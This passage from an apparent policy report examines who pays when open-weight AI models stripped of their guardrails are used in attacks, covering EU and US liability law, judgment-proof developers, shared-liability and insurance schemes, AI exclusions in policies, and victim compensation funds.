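The definition of a "substantial" modification could protect someone who strips a model's guardrails if the developer had already studied that risk. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial only if it increases or changes the danger and also alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. A developer that studies stripped copies of its model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, has foreseen the change. Read literally, the definition would then not cover stripping, and even a commercial modifier might avoid being treated as the manufacturer, though it would be liable if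 the developer had ignored the danger. An explanatory passage in the same law describes substantial modifications without this condition, so a court could avoid the odd result by choosing that passage over the definition.

The site is unlikely to be liable in either case. Online platforms can be treated like distributors if they let consumers make contracts with traders and lead the average consumer to think the product comes from the platform or from a trader it controls. A site that displays an uploader's name beside a free download falls well short of these conditions. Even a platform that meets them avoids liability if it identifies a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

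Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The patient could recover the costs of her injury, including those of recognised damage to her mental health. The hospital would need another legal basis, such as negligence, to recover its lost income or the cost of repairing its systems. Someone who suffered only a loss of privacy from a fake sexual image would have no claim, though a psychiatric illness caused by the image might qualify.

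The patient would get some help with proof. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over evidence, such as its tests of stripped copies, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from this test, which makes it easier to meet.

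### Which models the new rules cover

A directive gives the patient a claim against a company only once the member state has written it into national law, and the deadline for doing so is 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland found that by early November only Hungary and Croatia had finished, and 13 of the 27 members had reported no significant progress. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline.

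Models already on the market, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, remain under 1985 rules written mainly for physical goods. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that substantially modifying an older product after the new rules take effect may bring it under them. A company that removes GLM-5.3's guardrails in 2027 and sells the modified model could therefore face stricter liability than GLM-5.3's developer does.

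A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 amid concerns about over-regulation, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's own law.

Britain may move closer to the European rules. Its existing law on defective products covers AI mainly when it is part of a physical product. In October 2026 the Law Commission, the government's law reform adviser, provisionally proposed in *Product liability* that the law include software and AI, treat downloads as a form of supply, and clarify who is liable after a substantial modification. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow late in 2027.

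### Altered copies in American bills

California came close to making developers liable for harm done by copies of their models with the guardrails removed. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties, cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage, and comparable disasters.

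This duty extended to altered copies. A fine-tuned copy counted as a separate model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. If someone had spent $200 on removing a model's refusals, the original developer would still have had the duty of care. The one-third rule in the EU's AI Act has a similar effect, so under both laws the developer is expected to anticipate that guardrails can be removed cheaply.

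California's SB 1047 made feasible demands of developers. They would have had to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but no others, and harm from information that ordinary people could easily find elsewhere would not have counted. The state's attorney general could have sued under the bill, but it created no new claim for victims. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models when smaller ones might be equally dangerous.

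Lawmakers have since pulled in different directions:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Effect in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Gives the patient no new claim, though the published plan might serve as evidence |
| California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming its autonomy for the harm | Little, since a person directed the attack |
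| AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | Would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers under federal law | Would help the patient, but she would still have to deal with the modification |
| RISE Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | Would protect developers that disclose certain information from some lawsuits when professionals use their products | None, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client |

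The two Senate bills and the September 2026 draft that includes a duty of care will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Firms that cannot pay for a catastrophe

Suppose the patient wins $10 million. A large company can pay that, and the threat of such claims gives it a reason to be careful. But the damages from a catastrophe may be far more than the company owns. Economists and lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full.

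If a model has probability *p* of causing harm *H*, the expected harm is *pH*. A firm with assets *A* can lose no more than it has, so its expected payment is

*p* × min(*H*, *A*).

With a 0.1% chance of $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $100 million. A firm with $1 billion in assets expects to pay only $1 million, even if every court finds it liable.

| Who is liable | Assets | Expected payment |
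|---|---|---|
| An individual modifier | $10,000 | $10 |
| A small developer | $1 billion | $1 million |
| A large developer | $50 billion | $50 million |
| A developer that could pay in full | $100 billion | $100 million |

Suppose that a new guardrail costs $5 million and would halve the risk, preventing $50 million of expected harm. It would save the small developer only $500,000, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. Shifting liability from the small developer to the modifier would make matters much worse, because the modifier would face paying only $10, which is too little to deter anyone.

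The assumed harm is not extreme for a catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Victims would not receive most of their compensation, and firms would have too little reason to prevent a disaster.

### Punishing near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making firms pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens and leaves them unable to pay. If a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. In the hospital case, the patient's lawyers might seek these damages by showing that the same attack could have disabled a hundred hospitals.

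Suppose that such a near miss has probability *q*. To make up for the part of a catastrophe that the firm could never pay for, the punitive damages *D* would have to be

*D* = *p*(*H* − *A*) / *q*.

In the example, *p*(*H* − *A*) is 0.1% of $99 billion, or $99 million. If the chance of a near miss is 20%, *D* is $495 million, which the small developer could pay. If the chance is 5%, *D* rises to almost $2 billion and the firm is judgment-proof again. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that usually produce near misses before the worst harm occurs. A pathogen that one person makes and releases might cause that harm without a near miss first.

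Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, a punitive award of $495 million would be about 50 times the compensation. Legislation might help by making the payment a separate charge for creating the risk, though companies would surely challenge the law.

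Weil has also argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The patient would not have to show what precautions a careful developer would have taken, but would still have to prove causation. A strict liability law would have to state whether the developer is also liable for crimes that other people commit with altered copies. Kierans and colleagues report a partial precedent in nuclear law, where operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if they fail to provide adequate security. The closest parallel is the theft of a closed model's weights.

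Strict liability does nothing about a firm's inability to pay. It could also drive out developers whose models do more good than harm, because they would pay for the harm but receive little of the benefit that researchers and others get from using their models for free.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He models this on American funds that make insurers pay some claims against an insolvent competitor. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, judged by measures such as training compute, model size and AI revenue.

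In the example, the small developer would pay its $1 billion and leave $99 billion unpaid. If four equally risky rivals split the unpaid amount, each would owe $24.75 billion, an expected cost of $24.75 million. Together the five firms would face the full $100 million of expected harm, assuming the rivals could pay. Each rival would have a reason to watch the small developer, share safety tools with it and object to a reckless release. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that the firms could agree on safety standards.

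A firm might take more risks if its rivals have to pay for them. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible firm spend everything it has before its rivals owe anything. He also points out that a judgment-proof firm already leaves most of the cost to its victims, who have much less power than its rivals to make it change.

The scheme fits open-weight models less well. A formula based on computation and revenue would give a small share to an efficient company that publishes its weights for free, even if stripped copies of its model were unusually dangerous. Closed developers might also use their new influence to stop competitors from publishing anything. As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme has little effect if courts rarely find firms liable. In our case the company has good defences on duty, causation and the modifier's role, so its rivals might never have to pay.

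### Defendants out of reach

Even with better rules, the patient may not be able to make the modifier pay, and the attacker is no easier to collect from. She could ask a court to order the site to reveal who uploaded the model, but the site may have only a throwaway email address. If she does identify the modifier, he may live in a country whose courts will not enforce her judgment, or he may have no savings.

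The original developer may be abroad too. An American court can order a Chinese company to pay, but may be able to seize only what the company owns in the United States or in countries that cooperate. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive legal papers, which would make it easier to sue them but not necessarily to collect damages. Under the European directive, a victim can also sue an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, but someone who downloads weights directly may not have gone through either.

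Liability will therefore fall mainly on companies that have money and a local office. Those companies can often do the most to prevent harm, which is a reason to make them pay. But if a law applies only to domestic developers, attackers can use a foreign model, and some domestic companies may stop publishing weights without making anyone much safer.

Lawmakers could make it harder for uploaders to remain anonymous, for example by holding a site liable for a stripped model unless it can identify who uploaded it. This would extend the rule that already applies to European distributors of ordinary products. As with a ban on hosting, people could still share the files privately.

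If no liable party can pay, the European directive lets member states compensate victims through a special fund, preferably without public money. A fund paid for by developers would help the patient with her medical bills, but it would do little to deter the next attack unless each developer's contributions rose with the risks it took.

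## Can insurance cover the risk?

Gopal and colleagues wanted developers who release model weights to carry insurance against catastrophes. An insurer might pay some of the damages that a developer could not, and would want to know how dangerous the model was before agreeing to cover it. Both benefits depend on whether insurers are willing to sell this insurance.

### What an insurer needs

Unguarded models are hard to insure because they fall short on three things insurers need. An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. To set the premium, it needs records of past losses. It also needs many risks that rarely go wrong together, so that one bad year doesn't ruin it. Finally, it needs to be able to check how its customers behave, because insured people may take less care (moral hazard).

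Insurers lack reliable data on AI losses of any kind, according to the economics publication EconoFact. For catastrophes there is almost no data, and years without one prove little. If each model has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of no disaster in *n* model-years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that *p*, the annual chance of a disaster per model, is below 0.1%, an insurer would need about 3,000 model-years without a disaster. With twenty models, that would take 150 years, and the estimate would hold only if neither the models nor the attackers changed in that time.

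An insurer can check a developer's conduct when the model is closed. It can require the developer to run classifiers, monitor users and close accounts, and can refuse to renew the policy if the developer stops. Once the developer has published the model's weights, the conduct that matters most is that of the people who strip the guardrails and the people who use the stripped model, who are not the insurer's customers. The insurer's best opportunity is before the release, when it can test copies without guardrails and set the premium based on the results.

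The usual liability policy is also a poor fit for published weights. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) explains that policies for professional errors and for company leaders' decisions typically cover claims made during the policy period. If someone misused weights published in 2026 to cause harm in 2030, the developer would need a policy that was in force in 2030 and reached back to the release, but insurers might refuse to sell one by then.

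### When every claim arrives at once

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. It pays out an average of $10 million a year, whether the losses are independent or all happen together. But if they all happen together, it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a thousand.

Partial correlation matters too. If σ is the standard deviation of the yearly loss on one policy, a measure of how much it varies, and ρ is the correlation between any two policies, the standard deviation for *n* policies is

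*S* = σ √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

In the example, σ is about $316,000. With independent losses, *S* is $10 million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises *S* to $33 million, and a correlation of 1 raises it to $316 million.

The insurer must keep enough money in reserve for bad years, and investors expect a return for providing it. If the losses are independent, $50 million is enough in all but about one year in 1,700. If they come together, the insurer needs $10 billion. Suppose investors want 5% a year:

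| | Independent losses | All losses together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Reserve | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of the reserve per policy | $2,500 | $500,000 |
| Premium needed, before other expenses | $12,500 | $510,000 |

Few companies would pay $510,000 a year for $10 million of cover against a one-in-a-thousand risk. The insurer could charge less by keeping a smaller reserve, but then it could not pay its customers if they all claimed in the same year.

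Unguarded models could easily cause many losses at once. Many attackers can download the same unguarded model and use it to exploit the same flaw in software that thousands of hospitals run. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has made a similar point about mistakes by AI companies. He argues that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses from the same cause, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

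### Exclusions on paper and in use

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover losses it causes. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Aon estimates more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this sense. The law firm Fenwick compares this to the early years of cyber risk, when insurers found that ordinary policies might cover hacking, so they excluded it and then sold separate cyber policies.

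Insurers have begun to write AI exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, a category that includes libel. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury or damage from a company's products and finished work.

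The wording could affect victims of unguarded models as well as companies that use AI. The second form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI and isn't limited to AI the policyholder uses. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that such language may exclude losses only incidentally connected to AI. In the invented hospital case, the patient might also sue the hospital for poor security. If the hospital's general liability policy contained the broadest exclusion, its insurer might refuse to pay, even though the hospital had never used AI.

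W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further with an exclusion it calls "absolute" for policies that protect company leaders, professionals and managers of benefit plans. According to Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, the exclusion bars claims over the use or development of AI, statements about AI, breaches of AI laws, and official demands to investigate AI risks.

Filing an exclusion with a regulator allows an insurer to use it but does not add it to any policy. AIG and Great American filed exclusions too. In November 2025, AIG said it had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. By October 2026, AIG and Chubb could both use the Verisk wording, and an AIG spokesman said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, as much of the industry does.

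By mid-2026, according to one count, filings in 49 states included 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. But Bloomberg Law says their use has been limited so far and that older exclusions for cyber incidents or professional services are a greater worry for now. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

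### What AI policies pay for

A few companies sell policies written for AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* names Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, and Armilla, a start-up that works with the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Lloyd's also has links to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, and to Testudo, a British start-up.

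Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models. That could be enough for a company whose chatbot misleads some customers, but George Lewin-Smith, the head of Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Mosaic, a specialist insurer that covers some software with AI features, declined to cover models like ChatGPT because it considers their outputs "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware.

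The conditions of these policies limit what they could pay after an attack that uses a model stripped of its guardrails. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, which would probably exclude a copy that a stranger has stripped. Other policies exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out almost any large language model.

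Insurers often test a model before they cover it, by simulating its use and estimating its error rate. Underwriters also ask for evaluation results, records of human oversight, and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests. These checks may reveal poor guardrails, but how often a customer-service agent invents refund policies is a poor guide to what the same model would do for an attacker after someone has removed its refusals. An insurer covering misuse would also have to test for jailbreaks and tampering. It should choose the attacks itself, because defences against tampering have held up much better in their inventors' tests than in tests by others.

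Help Net Security warns that statements about governance in an insurance application can become warranties, which are promises that let the insurer refuse a claim if they are broken. A developer that describes its guardrails as hard to remove might lose its cover when someone removes them. This rewards honest applications, but it may also encourage developers to say as little as possible in them.

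### How frontier developers are insured

The largest developers have the usual general liability and cyber policies, but relatively little cover for AI-specific risks. In October 2025, OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people cited in Insurance Journal (2025), though another person said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.3% of a $100 billion catastrophe.

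PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has discussed putting investors' money into a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can set money aside for a year of heavy losses, but the risk stays with its owner, so no outside insurer loses money if the developer is careless.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that criminals could use its models to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in such a filing, so the warning isn't a forecast. But insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which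 was far less than a catastrophe could cost (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company has also promised to reimburse some losses without limit.

Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that commercial insurers could probably cover at most about $20 billion for one company, based on the largest existing arrangements, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators. That is 400 times Munich Re's limit and a fifth of a $100 billion loss. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay in claims, but they also need that money to back their policies for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

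Trout also expects existing policies to exclude several of the worst cases, including warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An attack that shut down a power grid could therefore leave both the developer and the victims without cover.

### Could insurers make developers more careful?

Insurance could still be useful if it made disasters less likely. Supporters often mention the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, write that it spread knowledge of fire prevention and encouraged people to build in brick. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that American car insurers today fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The car's buyer may care little about pedestrians,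 but the insurer has to pay when the car injures one.

In the liability example, a small developer had no financial reason to buy a $5 million guardrail that would halve its 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, because the guardrail would save it only $500,000. If the law required the developer to buy $20 billion of cover, the premium would be 0.1% of that, or $20 million, ignoring the insurer's other costs. If the insurer halved the premium for adding the guardrail, the developer would save $10 million, so it would buy the guardrail.

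That result requires the insurer to recognise the better guardrail and charge less for it. If it charges every developer the same, the saving falls back to $500,000. If the policy fully covered a smaller disaster, the company would have less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance. Insurers can base prices on closed models' measured resistance to jailbreaks, but nobody has reliable figures for how likely a model stripped of its guardrails is to cause a catastrophe.

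In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use the experience of cyber insurance to argue for pessimism about insuring AI. Hackers change their methods quickly, so insurers can't reliably predict the next attack from past claims, and AI has the same problem. Trout disagrees with the sceptics overall but lists the failures they have documented across the insurance industry. Some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or failed to agree on common standards. Some have even encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information that could be used against them in court.

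An AI developer could similarly avoid an insurer that demanded expensive data filtering by choosing one that did not. Cyber insurers have sometimes been stricter. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. But that rule was easy to check and known to work, whereas no defence against tampering has a comparable record of success.

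Trout accepts that insurers will probably not make developers safer by default. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, preferably from a single specialised mutual, an insurer that the major developers would own together. The mutual could insist on high standards because no rival could undercut it, and its members would have the same reason to watch each other as under Friedman's plan to make rivals pay. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

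Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) add in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that members could review each other's incidents and pay for safety research together. All three work for AIUC, which stands to gain if more developers need insurance, though Trout did the research for his 2025 paper before he joined.

A mutual insurer owned by frontier developers would have only a handful of members, so one disaster could exhaust its funds. It could also influence only its members. If a foreign developer that never joined released a model with no tamper resistance, the mutual would not have tested the model and would not have to compensate anyone it harmed.

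### The nuclear model

Private insurers were reluctant to cover the first American nuclear power stations because nobody knew how likely an accident was or how much damage it would do. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now provides two layers of compensation for victims. Since 2024 the owner of each site has had to buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the second layer can provide up to roughly $15 billion.

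The Act also caps the industry's liability at what Kierans and colleagues describe as the most insurance available to it. Congress decides whether to provide compensation beyond the cap. The cap makes nuclear power easier to finance, but it leaves victims of the worst accidents dependent on Congress and gives owners less reason to prevent damage they won't have to pay for.

The second layer would be harder to build for AI because fewer companies would share the cost. If the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index each contributed $158 million, they would raise only $1.4 billion. To match the nuclear layer, each would have to promise about $1.7 billion.

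Victims of a nuclear accident do not have to work out who was at fault, and this is the part of the nuclear system that would most help victims of an unguarded model. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, and the insurance covers other parties who might be responsible. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. Frontier developers would carry compulsory insurance and be liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, and could claim only against the developer.

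In the hospital case, it would then not matter that the modifier was anonymous or penniless. The patient would still have to show which model the attacker used and that the attack could easily have become a catastrophe. Making the developer the only possible defendant would also protect a company that sold models without guardrails for profit, unless the law let the developer recover its money from anyone who deliberately removed them.

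A reactor also stays where its owner built it, so inspectors can return every year. An open-weight developer would be paying to insure copies it could neither find nor repair, and its insurer could set conditions only before the release. A high premium might stop the developer from releasing the model. That would be reasonable if the model were exceptionally dangerous, but wasteful if people could already download an equivalent one.

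### Government help with the largest losses

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism, so Congress created a programme under which insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and the government shares the largest losses. Under terms set in 2019, the government pays only if the industry's losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, then 20% of its remaining losses, and the government pays the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million plus 20% of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The programme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year.

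Because this scheme supports the victim's own insurance, nobody has to sue a developer or find whoever modified the model. But the Treasury must first certify the attack as terrorism, which depends partly on the attacker's motive. If nobody knows who attacked the hospital, it may be unclear whether the motive was terrorism or extortion. A version for AI would need a different test, such as the size of the loss or the number of organisations hit at once.

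Through the programme, the Treasury also gathers information that could help with correlated losses. Each year it describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. Scenarios can include cyberattacks on cloud companies and data centres, according to the online magazine AI Frontiers. Officials could use a similar exercise to estimate in advance what insurers would owe if someone used one model stripped of its guardrails against a thousand hospitals.

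*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) combines several of these ideas. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back insurers against the rarest and largest losses. Cheap government backing would give everyone less reason to be careful, so Trout suggests charging developers premiums that rise with the risk and spending the money on safety.

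Investors could carry some of the risk too. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which earn investors high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A bond that pays out when losses pass a set amount would do so regardless of who modified the model, but one that pays only when a court holds the developer liable would face the same problems with proving duty and causation.

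### Paying victims when nobody is insured

A hospital can reduce its dependence on all these schemes by insuring itself. Many cyber policies pay to restore computer systems and replace lost income, even when the attacker is unknown. The insurer may then sue whoever was responsible, but it has the same trouble finding a defendant. Because the hospital pays the premium, its policy gives developers no reason to improve their guardrails. The policy may improve the hospital's own security, which helps against attackers whatever model they use.

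The injured patient needs a different remedy, such as a compensation fund. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, set up in 1946, compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. Motor insurers pay for it and pass the cost on to their customers. A similar fund for AI could pay someone injured through the use of a stripped model without waiting for the police to identify who modified it. It could also cover losses that the European directive leaves out, such as the loss of privacy from a fake sexual image.

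A fund would have to decide how much proof to require. If victims had to show which model the attacker used, many would get nothing. If the fund paid for every cyberattack on a hospital, developers would pay for crimes in which AI played no part. Paying when AI probably made a material difference might be a workable compromise, though experts would often disagree about whether it had.

Whether the scheme also prevented harm would depend on how it raised money. A levy on revenue would fall mostly on closed developers, but people strip guardrails from open-weight models. A charge at release could match the risk more closely. If an open-weight model added a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion disaster in the months before a rival matched it, the charge would be the expected loss of $1 million. If data filtering halved that chance, the developer would save $500,000, while running the filter might cost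 $83,000 for a $10 million model.

Someone would have to estimate that 0.1%, and tests of copies with their guardrails removed are much better for comparing the danger of two models than for estimating a probability. The fund would also struggle to collect from developers with no business in the country. It could still compensate people harmed with those developers' models, but domestic developers would bear the cost, much as insured drivers in Britain pay for accidents caused by uninsured ones.
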